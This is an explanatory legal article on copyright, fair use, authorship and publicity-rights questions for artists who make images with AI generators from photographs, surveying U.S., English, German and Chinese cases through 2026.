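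An artist can infringe copyright by using an output that reproduces a photograph they have never seen. American copyright law doesn't require intent, and a person who prints the output or posts it online makes and distributes new copies of whatever it contains. In 1976 a federal court in New York held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the song "He's So Fine". An artist who never saw the photograph has a better excuse than Harrison, who knew the song, but a photographer can argue that the generator did the copying and that the artist then published the result. American courts have not settled how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

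This risk differs across the three examples. "Migrant Mother" is so widely reproduced that a generator may well have memorised it, but a near copy of Lange's picture is harmless in the United States because it is in the public domain there. Asking for a colour version is slightly riskier, since the model may also have learned from modern colourised copies. In example B, an artist who types the musician's name could get something close to a widely circulated press photograph by someone other than the photographer of the 1985 portrait. The private person in example C is unlikely to appear in the training images often enough for the model to memorise a particular picture.

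An artist can also use the third step of Carlini and colleagues' method at home, by running the same instruction several times with different random noise and no uploaded photograph. If the results share nearly the same pose, crop and background, the model may be reproducing one training photograph, which a reverse image search may find. Instructions that quote the title or caption of a famous photograph are the most important to test.

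Adobe and several other companies promise to cover some business customers' legal costs if an output infringes. These promises commonly exclude claims about material the customer uploaded, so they offer little protection to an artist whose legal risk comes from the source photograph.

If an open model's file is itself a copy of the pictures it has memorised, someone who downloads it to run at home could infringe copyright even if no output does. European courts disagree on this point. In November 2025 the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks the answer depends on how much protected expression a model retains. No photographer appears to have pursued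 an individual for downloading a model.

### Is training itself fair use?

Developers acknowledge copying photographs to train a generator, and in the United States they defend the copying as fair use. They argue that the copies serve a new purpose, because the model extracts general patterns from them and the public never sees them. The artist's defence of a private upload is similar, although training creates a product that can make an unlimited number of pictures and the upload is used for only one.

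In May 2025 the Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on training. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Research use would usually be safer than commercial use that produces competing work, especially if the developer obtained the originals illegally. The most disputed part was a theory of market harm called market dilution. For example, a photographer who sells stock pictures of golden retrievers could lose income even if no output resembles her photographs, because buyers who can generate a similar kind of picture for almost nothing may stop paying for hers. The theory counts this loss against the developer under the fourth fair use factor. The Office acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

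Two federal judges in California disagreed about the theory a month later, both in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model was fair use. He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. He also held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over the piracy, so the payment doesn't set a price for training. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

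In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had offered no real evidence of dilution. He expected that authors with better evidence would often win. The law professor Sag points out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that this part of the opinion was not necessary to the decision and that neither side had briefed the issue. Other judges can disregard it.

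The U.S. Department of Justice sided with the developers on 1 September 2026, in a statement filed in the combined copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. It described training on text as exceedingly transformative and the market dilution theory as "deeply flawed", according to the blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*. The Department argued against dilution that courts judge each use separately under *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, so harm from outputs is irrelevant to the earlier act of training. It also argued that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition by new works that take none of their expression.

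The Department also warned that "paid licensing" would leave American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*), and that only the largest companies could afford the fees. The judge is free to ignore the Department's statement. Sag largely agrees with the economic argument, and thinks licensing can work for a few valuable collections but not for billions of items.

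The first of the Department's two reasons can help or hurt an artist. If training and outputs are separate uses, a court could accept a developer's fair use defence for training but reject that of a user who publishes a photograph the model memorised.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed a brief in the same case in October 2026 in response to OpenAI's motions. The group denies that training has a transformative purpose and argues that *Warhol v. Goldsmith* undermined the older fair use decisions that developers rely on. It also argues that a licensing market for AI already exists, so unlicensed training costs copyright owners fees. Both California judges had rejected that argument. Chhabria considered it circular, because owners lose those fees only if the law requires developers to pay them. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market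 in licences for AI training.

One of the deals in the Alliance's brief, an October 2025 agreement between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity, involves photographs. But it mainly lets Perplexity display them in its answers, so it is weak evidence of a market for training images.

The statement and most of the rulings concern language models, and developers may find it harder to defend training on photographs. People use a language model to write emails and translate, while an image generator mostly produces pictures, which is also what photographers sell.

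### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the developer Ross Intelligence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. The trial court had done the same in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions.

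Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, but the court looked at the purpose of the training, which was to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross could have drawn its questions from some ten million court opinions that were free to use, and the judges did not accept convenience as a reason to copy the headnotes.

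Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. The Copyright Alliance thinks it should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Mills goes further and describes the ruling as a bar to fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which is broader than the opinion supports. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative. It only returned passages from existing opinions. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all, an objection that has little bearing on photographs.

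The court's reasoning could still matter for pictures. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test it almost immediately. A photographer could argue that a generator exists to supply pictures, as a stock library does, and that the developer could have trained it on free pictures. The developer's best answer is that Ross set out to replace one product, while an image generator has many uses that a photographer's catalogue doesn't serve. California courts, which have the main American cases about photographs, don't have to follow the Third Circuit.

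### The lawsuits about photographs

EVOX Productions brought the American case that most directly concerns photographs. The company photographs almost every car model sold in the United States and licenses the pictures to dealers and websites such as Kelley Blue Book. On 2 July 2026 it sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and the art website DeviantArt in Los Angeles. In its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the company alleges that LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures, includes over 100,000 EVOX photographs, and that Stability AI helped pay for the dataset in order to train Stable Diffusion. EVOX makes separate claims about the training and about the images that the generators produce. Motions to dismiss were pending in October 2026.

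EVOX is well placed to show market harm, because it has registered copyrights, an established licensing business and customers who want the kind of pictures that generators make. It also used a robots.txt file to ask automated programs not to collect pages from its website. Its claim about outputs looks weaker. EVOX says its pictures are recognisable because they combine creative choices such as the angle of the wheels, the height of the camera and the soft grey reflections along the doors. But anyone may photograph a car against a white background, so an output would have to reproduce that combination closely to infringe. Dealers also need pictures of the exact model on sale, so a generated car with the wrong headlights would not replace an EVOX photograph.

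Getty Images has made similar claims on a larger scale, alleging that Stability AI copied more than 12 million of its photographs. It moved its American lawsuit from Delaware to California in August 2025. In its English case, Getty dropped the claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped the claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the instructions that had produced them. The High Court therefore never decided whether training on photographs is lawful. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over distorted copies of its watermarks in images from early versions of the model. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

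Kneschke's case against LAION is further along, but LAION compiled a dataset and did not train a generator, so even a clear ruling in its favour may not settle whether training is lawful. Under German law, an owner can opt out of data mining for works available online, but only in machine-readable form. The picture agency had objected to automated copying in ordinary language in its website's terms. The appeal court in Hamburg found the download lawful partly because it was not satisfied that software could act on this objection in 2021. A photographer with a robots.txt file like EVOX's would have a better argument. The Federal Court of Justice may say more about this when it rules on Kneschke's appeal.

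### Generators built from free pictures

An artist who doesn't want to depend on the outcome of these cases can look for a generator whose developer used only public domain or licensed pictures. Researchers have assembled several collections for this purpose:

| Collection | Size | Basis for using the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PD12M (2024) | 12.4 million | Public domain or CC0 labels from museums, Wikimedia Commons and similar sources |
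| Megalith-10M (2024) | About 10 million | Flickr labels, including CC0, US government work and "no known copyright restrictions" |
| CommonCatalog (2023) | About 70 million, of which some 25 million allow commercial use | Creative Commons licences that the photographers chose, mostly on Flickr |

Spawning, the company that made PD12M, filtered the pictures for quality and wrote new captions by machine. It lets people report pictures that should not be there, and it hosts the files itself so that a picture can't change or disappear after someone has checked it. None of these teams investigated each photograph's copyright, which would be impossible at this size. They relied on labels, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into the collections.

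The photographs in CommonCatalog are openly licensed, but most are not in the public domain. Their photographers kept the copyright and normally require credit, and nobody has settled how a generator could credit millions of people.

Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues trained the CommonCanvas models on this collection. *CommonCanvas* (2023) reports that people rated the largest model's pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, though it was trained on less than 3% as many pictures. It was worse at depicting particular famous people, which is a drawback for a portrait artist but also makes it less likely to reproduce a memorised celebrity photograph. The similar ratings could help photographers in court, because they weaken the argument that developers had to copy billions of protected pictures. But Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022, so matching it doesn't show that free pictures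 alone could produce a generator as good as today's best.

Many of the Flickr pictures had no useful caption, so the CommonCanvas team used another AI model to describe them. That model had been trained partly on pictures collected from across the web. The generator was not trained on those pictures, but the project still relied on them indirectly, through the captions.

Because free pictures are in short supply, companies have tried training on pictures they have the right to license. Freepik, a stock picture company, released F Lite in 2025 after training it on about 80 million pictures from its own collection. Adobe trained Firefly mainly on its stock library, together with openly licensed and public domain material. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated pictures that contributors had uploaded to the stock library. Some were made with Midjourney,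 whose developer is defending copyright lawsuits over its own training. A licence from a photographer also doesn't show that the people in the pictures consented.

A generator trained this way can't make a protected source photograph safe to use. If the artist in example B uploads the musician's portrait to CommonCanvas at a strength of 0.3, the output will keep the photographer's choice of pose and lighting, just as Stable Diffusion's output would.

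## Who owns an image generated from a public domain photograph?

In the United States, an artist who generates an image from a public domain photograph owns copyright only in what they add themselves. Under section 103(b) of the Copyright Act, copyright in a derivative work covers only the material its author contributed, so the photograph stays free for everyone else to use. The requirement of human authorship also excludes whatever the generator added. An artist who typed only a one-line request for an oil painting therefore probably has no copyright in the image.

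The limit in section 103(b) matters less to people who work by hand. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), the federal appeals court in New York found that engravings of public domain paintings differed enough from the paintings to have their own copyright. It suggested that even a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder could count. An image generator may change a picture far more than the engravers did, but no person makes the changes.

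### What the courts have settled

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and claimed no creative role for himself. The Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place but did not make it binding on other appeals courts.

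IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that the appeals court expressly did not decide how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool. Most artists give a generator some direction, so *Thaler* doesn't resolve their cases.

### Why prompts are not enough

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), from the U.S. Copyright Office, is the fullest American guidance on this question. Courts don't have to follow it, but it explains how the Office decides which works to register. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over an output to make them its author, at least with the technology then available. It compared prompts to a client's instructions to a painter, which do not normally make the client an author of the painting, even if they are detailed.

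To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also listed many requirements for the light, focus and style. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, left out the detailed wood that the prompt specified, and showed a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the next time.

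In the Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not help a user claim copyright either, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. The Office also agreed with the Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia University, that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act", so choosing the best result does not help.

In comments to the Office, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, arguing that someone who gives enough detail for the output to reflect their own conception should be its author. Some commenters also pointed out that a wildlife photographer can own a picture from an unattended camera without controlling where the animal stands. The Office replied that the photographer still chooses the angle, location and exposure. Its test is how much of the expression a person controls, not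 whether they can predict the result.

The Office accepted that better tools might change its conclusion. An editor that recolours one sleeve and nothing else gives the artist more control than the Office's cat prompt did. But the artist may still have supplied only an idea, such as "a red sleeve", and left the program to determine how the folds and shadows look.

### When the artist's own work shows in the output

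An artist has a stronger claim if they give the generator something they made themselves. Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face with stems and rosebuds and uploaded the drawing to Stable Diffusion with a prompt for a young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. According to the Center for Art Law (2023), Kashtanova also used a separate tool to control the viewer's perspective. The picture, "Rose Enigma", looks realistic and three-dimensional but keeps the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the leaves.

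The Office registered "Rose Enigma", but only for the parts of Kashtanova's drawing that viewers can clearly see in the output and separate from the generator's work. Kashtanova disclaimed the rest, including the realistic lips and the background lighting. Other people can therefore copy the generator's lighting, but not the layout Kashtanova drew.

A public domain photograph doesn't give the artist the same advantage. If Lange's composition is visible in an output made from "Migrant Mother" (example A), the human expression is Lange's, not the artist's. To benefit from the approach in "Rose Enigma", the artist would have to add something of their own before generating the image, such as a drawing of another figure beside the mother, and that addition would have to remain visible in the output.

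### Arranging and editing outputs

Copyright can also cover a creative arrangement of AI-generated material. Kashtanova's earlier comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, combined their own text with Midjourney pictures. The Office protected the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025) notes that Kashtanova had worked through many versions of those pictures, but the Office thought Midjourney users had too little control over the pictures to be their authors.

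The Copyright Office applied the same principle to a single image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese". Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI company Invoke, generated a picture of a woman and then used inpainting, which regenerates a selected area and leaves the rest alone. He made about 35 such edits, adding elements that included a slice of melted cheese. The Office at first refused to register the picture, but accepted it in January 2025 after he sent a time-lapse video of his work. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, so it would not stop someone from cutting out the cheese and using it elsewhere.

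Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Originality in the Age of AI* (2025) cautions against treating such registrations as breakthroughs for AI-generated works. The Office had already registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and the applicants usually succeeded by excluding that material from their claims.

The Office generally refuses to register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so an artist who places one generated figure on one generated background may have nothing to register. Hand edits can also add copyright if they are creative enough, but improving the colour and removing noise don't meet that standard.

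### The Suryast case

Ankit Sahni's dispute with the Office concerns "Suryast", an image-to-image picture he made from his own photograph of a sunset over a building. He uploaded the photograph to an AI painting app called RAGHAV. He then uploaded Vincent van Gogh's "The Starry Night" as the style to apply, and chose a number that set how strongly the app should apply that style.

In December 2021 Sahni applied to register "Suryast", listing RAGHAV as a co-author. He later asked to be named as the only author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the work in June 2022 and again in April 2023. Its Review Board, which hears final appeals within the Office, issued the last refusal that December in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023).

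Sahni made three main arguments to the Board:

- The app was an assistive tool, like a camera or photo-editing software.
- His choices produced the sunset, the clouds, the outline of the building, the large area of sky and the Van Gogh style.
- The photograph was an early stage of "Suryast", like a painter's sketch, so the Board should consider his work on both together.

The Board rejected all three. It found that RAGHAV had determined how the two pictures were combined, including the placement of the elements and the colours. It considered Sahni's choice of style only an idea, and his choice of a single number for the style's strength too trivial to protect. Sahni had also said elsewhere that the app "chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette". The Board treated the photograph as a separate work, which he could register on its own.

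This decision is hard to reconcile with "Rose Enigma", since Kashtanova's drawing was also a separate work. In its 2025 report, the Office explained that "Suryast", unlike "Rose Enigma", did not clearly show the work the applicant had uploaded. But the Board had not relied on that, and referred to expressive elements of the photograph that also appear in "Suryast". A better distinction may be that Kashtanova claimed only the drawing, while Sahni claimed the whole picture.

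On 8 May 2026 Sahni's company sued the Office in a federal court in California. IP & Media Law Updates explains that the company relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The company argues that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI instead of examining what Sahni had done. If the company wins, the court might only order the Office to reconsider, without deciding that Sahni owns the picture.

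IP & Media Law Updates considers Sahni's case potentially stronger than Allen's, discussed below, because Sahni began with his own photograph. It also asks what the Office would want him to disclaim. The obvious answer is the brushwork and colours, given what he has said about the app. An artist who applies the same style to "Migrant Mother" has a much weaker claim than Sahni, because they chose only the style and its strength.

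### Allen and his 600 prompts

Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. He then edited the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI program, Gigapixel. According to Holland & Knight (2023), the Copyright Office's Review Board thought his Photoshop edits might be registrable, but required him to disclaim what Midjourney and Gigapixel had contributed. He refused, and in September 2024 he sued the Office in a federal court in Colorado.

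Allen argues that the Office is stricter with AI users than with photographers, who own their pictures even when chance plays a part. The Supreme Court faced a similar dispute over a photograph of Oscar Wilde in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic v. Sarony* (1884). As the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* explains, the company that had copied the portrait argued that a machine had produced it. The Court upheld the photographer's copyright.

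*Sarony* helps Allen because it shows that using a machine does not rule out authorship. But the Court based its decision on what the photographer had done himself, such as posing Wilde and arranging the costume and draperies. The government argues that Allen gave Midjourney only ideas, and that Midjourney determined how the image expressed them. It adds that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had agreed to disclaim the rest.

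Both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial and finished their written arguments by early 2026. Neither the Colorado court nor the California court appears to have ruled by early December. Allen's case may matter more than Sahni's to someone who uses a public domain photograph, because it tests whether instructions alone can make a person the author. If Allen wins, an artist who directs a long series of specific changes to "Migrant Mother" would have a better claim to own those changes.

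### Prompting in German law

German courts are more open in principle to copyright based on prompting. In the Düsseldorf dispute over a comic made from a photograph of a dog, the appeal court accepted that an AI-generated image can have copyright if the user's personality shows in it. According to heise online, the user might achieve this through very detailed settings, specific corrections during prompting, or a creative choice among many intermediate results. The user has to prove this creative influence, and the maker of the comic did not.

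A local court in Munich examined actual prompts on 13 February 2026. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) concerns a man who had generated three logos for his website and sued an acquaintance for copying them. The court found no copyright in any of the logos:

| Logo | The man's instructions | Why he had no copyright |
|---|---|---|
| A law book floating in front of a laptop | A two-line request | It contained no creative decisions |
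| An envelope in front of a building with columns | A tested prompt of 1,700 characters | It was mostly general and let the program choose among shapes and colours |
| A handshake and a ringing bell | A prompt, a choice among four results, then a series of corrections | The corrections were mostly technical or vague, such as a request for a "more artistic" bell |

The man compared himself to a sculptor who checks a statue after each cut. For the envelope logo, the court thought he was more like a client commissioning work. It held that prompts can create copyright only if their creative elements dominate the output. The time he spent and his paid subscription made no difference. Other courts don't have to follow this decision, but it shows how hard the test may be to meet.

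The Beijing Internet Court, by contrast, recognized copyright in a Stable Diffusion image in 2023 because the user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments. An artist may therefore own the copyright to an image in one country while anyone can copy it in another.

### What the artist owns in example A

Suppose an artist uploads "Migrant Mother" and asks for oil paintings that show the family in a present-day motel room. The artist takes pieces from eight outputs, combines them into one picture, and then paints a patterned quilt over the mother's shoulders by hand in an image editor. In the United States, the rights would probably divide like this:

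| Part of the picture | What the artist can claim | What a rival can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lange's pose, framing and light | Nothing | All of it |
| The generator's brushwork, colours and motel room | Nothing | All of it |
| The arrangement of pieces from the eight outputs | The arrangement, if it is creative enough | Single pieces, but not the arrangement |
| The hand-painted quilt | The quilt as painted | The idea of a quilt, but not this design |

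On the registration form, the artist should exclude Lange's photograph and the AI-generated material, and claim the arrangement and the quilt. A short description of the AI-generated material is enough, such as "figures and background generated by artificial intelligence". The Office requires applicants to disclose more than a trivial amount of such material. Leaving it out is risky, because the Office cut back Kashtanova's original registration for *Zarya of the Dawn* after learning that the pictures were AI-generated.

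A rival who sells an exact copy of the finished print would probably infringe, since the copy includes the quilt and the arrangement. But a rival can download Lange's photograph from the Library of Congress, enter the same prompt and sell a picture of a similar family in a similar motel room. The two pictures may look very much alike, but the artist has no claim if the similarities come only from Lange's photograph and the generator.

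Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends keeping a record of human edits. For this artist, that could mean saving the eight outputs and a layered file that shows the quilt separately. If the Copyright Office refuses registration, the artist can still sue someone who copies the picture, but has to persuade the court that it contains enough human work.

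If the artist had stopped at the first output, a rival could copy the whole picture. The provider may say in its terms that users own their outputs, but a contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. At most, the provider agrees not to claim the picture, and that agreement doesn't bind a rival who finds the picture online.

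## Can a living person object to appearing in an output?

A living person can usually object if an advertiser uses a recognisable output of them without their consent. Objecting to an art print is harder because American law treats pictures as speech, though California and New York protect that speech differently. The copyright status of the source photograph has little effect on most of these claims.

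A photograph's public domain status or CC0 release does not mean that the person shown has consented to its use. If a use needs consent, the artist has to get it from that person, and New York requires it in writing.

### The older claims

People who object to an output mostly rely on state law that is much older than image generators. New York passed its statute in 1903 and California in 1971. These are the main claims:

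| Claim | What the person has to show |
|---|---|
| California Civil Code § 3344 | Someone knowingly used their likeness on a product or in advertising without consent |
| California's common law right of publicity | Someone used their identity for gain without consent, and this harmed them |
| New York Civil Rights Law §§ 50 and 51 | Someone used their picture or likeness in New York for advertising or trade without written consent |
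| False light (California, but not New York) | Someone publicly gave a false impression of them that a reasonable person would find highly offensive |
| Defamation | Someone made a false factual claim that damaged their reputation |

California's statute protects everyone, including people who aren't famous. According to Public.law's *Civil Code section 3344*, a successful claimant receives at least $750, or the actual damages if those are higher, plus the profits from the use. The claimant must prove only the gross revenue, and the artist must then prove any expenses. But the losing side pays the winner's legal fees, which is a serious risk for someone with a $750 claim. Since January 2026, the statute has also provided for court orders to take a picture down, normally within two business days.

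In the California Supreme Court's *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), an artist argued that the law covered only advertising. The court disagreed and held that a lithograph or T-shirt with a portrait on it is itself a product. The case concerned dead performers, but section 3344 contains the same phrase, so an artist who sells prints in California may face a claim even if they never used the picture in advertising.

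New York's law is narrower because it covers only advertising and trade. The New York State Senate's *Right of privacy* (2024) makes a violation a misdemeanour. Under the companion section, *Action for injunction and for damages* (2024), the person can ask a court to stop the use and award damages, and a jury can award additional damages if the use was knowing.

False light and defamation claims don't require a sale. Suppose an artist generates a photorealistic picture of the musician in example B collapsed outside a bar, and posts it for free. To win a defamation case, a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, while a private person needs to prove only negligence. An artist who invented the scene would struggle to deny knowing that it never happened. The better defence is that no reasonable viewer would take the picture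 for a record of real events, which is easier to argue if it looks like a stained-glass window than if it looks like a photograph. A clear "AI-generated" label supports the same defence, but it wouldn't excuse using someone's face to advertise a product.

### When is an altered face still recognisable?

A person has no publicity claim over an output if nobody could recognise them in it. Under section 3344, a person is recognisable in a photograph if someone looking with the naked eye could reasonably determine that it shows them. People in a crowd generally can't sue unless the picture singles them out. An output isn't strictly a photograph, but the statute also covers likenesses. Courts have used a similar test to find that a detailed drawing can be a likeness, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law*.

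The leading example is a 1994 beer advertisement with a drawing of an old-time baseball pitcher about to throw. The artist had worked from a newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe at the 1949 World Series and changed the number on his uniform. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit let Newcombe's claim go ahead, partly because his stance might be distinctive enough to identify him. An artist who uses a stick-figure guide to copy a famous performer's pose could therefore face a similar claim, even if the generator supplies a new face.

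New York's highest court reached a similar result in 1984. A photographer had taken a picture of a mother and daughter from behind as they bathed in a stream, and an advertiser used it to sell a cellulite treatment. Neither face was visible, but the woman's husband recognised them both in a magazine, and the court held that a jury could find them identifiable. An artist who changes only the face may therefore leave a person identifiable by their hair, build, clothing or setting.

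But a general resemblance isn't enough. In 2018 the same court ruled against the actress Lindsay Lohan, who said that a video game had copied her. It accepted that a computer-generated figure could be a portrait, but found that this one showed only a generic young woman at the beach. California's common law right goes further, because it protects identity as well as likeness. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let the game-show host Vanna White sue under that right over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside her show's letter board. The court held that the robot wasn't her likeness under California's statute.

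A generator can also produce a face that resembles a stranger's by accident. An artist who asked for an invented person has a good argument under California's statute, which requires knowing use. The common law right does not, and New York's statute requires knowledge only for extra damages. The stranger would still have to show that the picture depicts them, and a chance resemblance suggests that it doesn't. The artist's position is weaker if they typed the person's name, uploaded their photograph or kept selling the picture after a complaint. It is also weaker if the generator reproduced a memorised photograph, because the output then shows a real person.

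Legislators have tried to make these statutes more explicit about AI. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California's SB 11 would have specified that a likeness in section 3344 includes a digital replica. The governor vetoed the bill in October 2025. In New York, the *right to your own image act* (LegiPlex) would add likenesses "created or altered by digitization" to section 50. Both states' laws already cover likenesses, so they probably cover a plainly recognisable output without either change. Separate laws, some proposed and some in force, deal with digital replicas and sexual images.

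### California's transformative test

Gary Saderup, the artist in *Comedy III*, sold lithographs and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges without permission from the company that owned the rights to the comedy act, whose members had all died. The lower courts thought reproductions of a drawing had no free speech protection. The California Supreme Court disagreed, but still ruled against him because he had added too little to the performers' likenesses. The judgment cost him his $75,000 profit and $150,000 in legal fees.

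The court held that free speech protects a picture of a celebrity if the artist has transformed the likeness into something more than a likeness. A judge asks whether the likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or "the very sum and substance of the work in question". The artist's skill doesn't count for much, because a beautifully drawn portrait can still be a literal depiction. In close cases, the judge can also ask whether the picture's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it comes mainly from the artist's creativity, skill and reputation, the picture is probably protected.

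Two years later, the same court applied the test to two living musicians, Johnny and Edgar Winter, in *Winter v. DC Comics*. A comic book had turned them into the Autumn brothers, half-human, half-worm villains who died in an underground gun battle. The court ruled for the publisher. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2010) explains, the distorted characters were transformative, unlike Saderup's conventional portraits.

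A realistic output may therefore be harder to defend than a distorted one. In 2011 a Californian appeals court considered a video game in which players could make computer-generated versions of the band No Doubt perform in outer space. The setting didn't protect the game's publisher, because the figures were literal copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous. A photorealistic output of the musician in example B playing guitar on the moon could lack protection for the same reason.

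Combining a real face with invented elements does not always defeat the person's objection. Hallmark sold a greeting card with a photograph of Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body, and Hilton sued. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit let her claim continue because the scene resembled an episode of her television programme and a jury might not find enough new expression in it.

The test gives more protection to a drawing of someone as a worm than to a flattering portrait, though most people would rather appear in the portrait. The California Supreme Court explained that the right of publicity protects the economic value of fame and isn't a right to censor unwelcome portrayals. Fans who want a picture of the Winters are unlikely to buy one of the Autumn brothers instead, so the comic doesn't take those sales. A person whose main complaint is humiliation has to rely on false light or defamation,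 but a court is less likely to treat an obvious fantasy as a factual claim.

### Why "transformative" means something else in fair use

The California court took the word "transformative" from the first fair use factor but declined to adopt the rest of the doctrine. It couldn't see how factors such as the amount copied would help decide a case about a person's face.

To decide fair use, a judge compares the purpose of the new picture with that of the photograph. Under California's publicity law, the judge instead compares the picture with the person and looks for expression beyond the likeness.

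Publicity and copyright claims over similar images can have different outcomes. *Comedy III* cited Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits as an example of social criticism that free speech could protect against a publicity claim. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, however, new meaning wasn't enough to justify licensing his portrait of Prince to a magazine without the photographer's permission.

Conversely, if an artist makes a literal portrait from a face embedding, the sitter may have a strong claim and the photographer a weak one.

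### New York's protection of art

New York courts generally don't ask whether an artist has transformed a likeness, because they don't treat art as advertising or trade. In *Simeonov v. Tiegs* (1993), a sculptor planned to sell 20 bronze busts of the model Cheryl Tiegs for $20,000 each. A city court held that an artist can make a recognisable likeness without consent and sell at least a limited number of copies.

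Legal protection for art can cover even straightforward photographs of strangers. The photographer Philip-Lorca diCorcia used hidden equipment to photograph people in Times Square. One of them, Erno Nussenzweig, objected on religious grounds to the exhibition and sale of the picture of him. The trial judge ruled against him in *Nussenzweig v. DiCorcia* (2006), partly because the photograph was art. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 2007 because he had sued more than a year after the picture was first published, so it did not decide whether art is exempt.

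In the strongest test, Arne Svenson used a telephoto lens to photograph people at home in a glass-walled building opposite his studio, including the Foster family's children. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a trial judge found that Svenson could lawfully use the pictures to promote his exhibition because it was newsworthy, and that his right to free expression included selling them. An appeals court upheld the result in 2015, though it found Svenson's conduct troubling and invited the legislature to act.

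An AI portrait of a stranger would probably receive similar protection in New York if the artist exhibits it or sells a small edition. But the artists in these cases all had galleries or established practices. A judge may be less willing to treat thousands of generated portraits sold on phone cases as art.

### Hoepker v. Kruger

*Hoepker v. Kruger* (2002), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, involved a photograph that had been in the public domain, an artwork made from it and an objection by the woman in the photograph. In 1960 the German photographer Thomas Hoepker photographed Charlotte Dabney holding a large magnifying glass over her right eye. A German magazine published the picture once. Hoepker did not renew the American copyright, so it lapsed in 1988.

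Two years later the artist Barbara Kruger cropped and enlarged the photograph, transferred it to silkscreen and added red blocks with the words "It's a small world but not if you have to clean it." The Museum of Contemporary Art in Los Angeles bought the work. In 1999 and 2000 that museum and then the Whitney Museum in New York showed it in an exhibition of Kruger's art. The image also appeared in the catalogue, on five-storey billboards in Manhattan, and on postcards, magnets and T-shirts in the museum shops. Hoepker and Dabney sued in September 2000.

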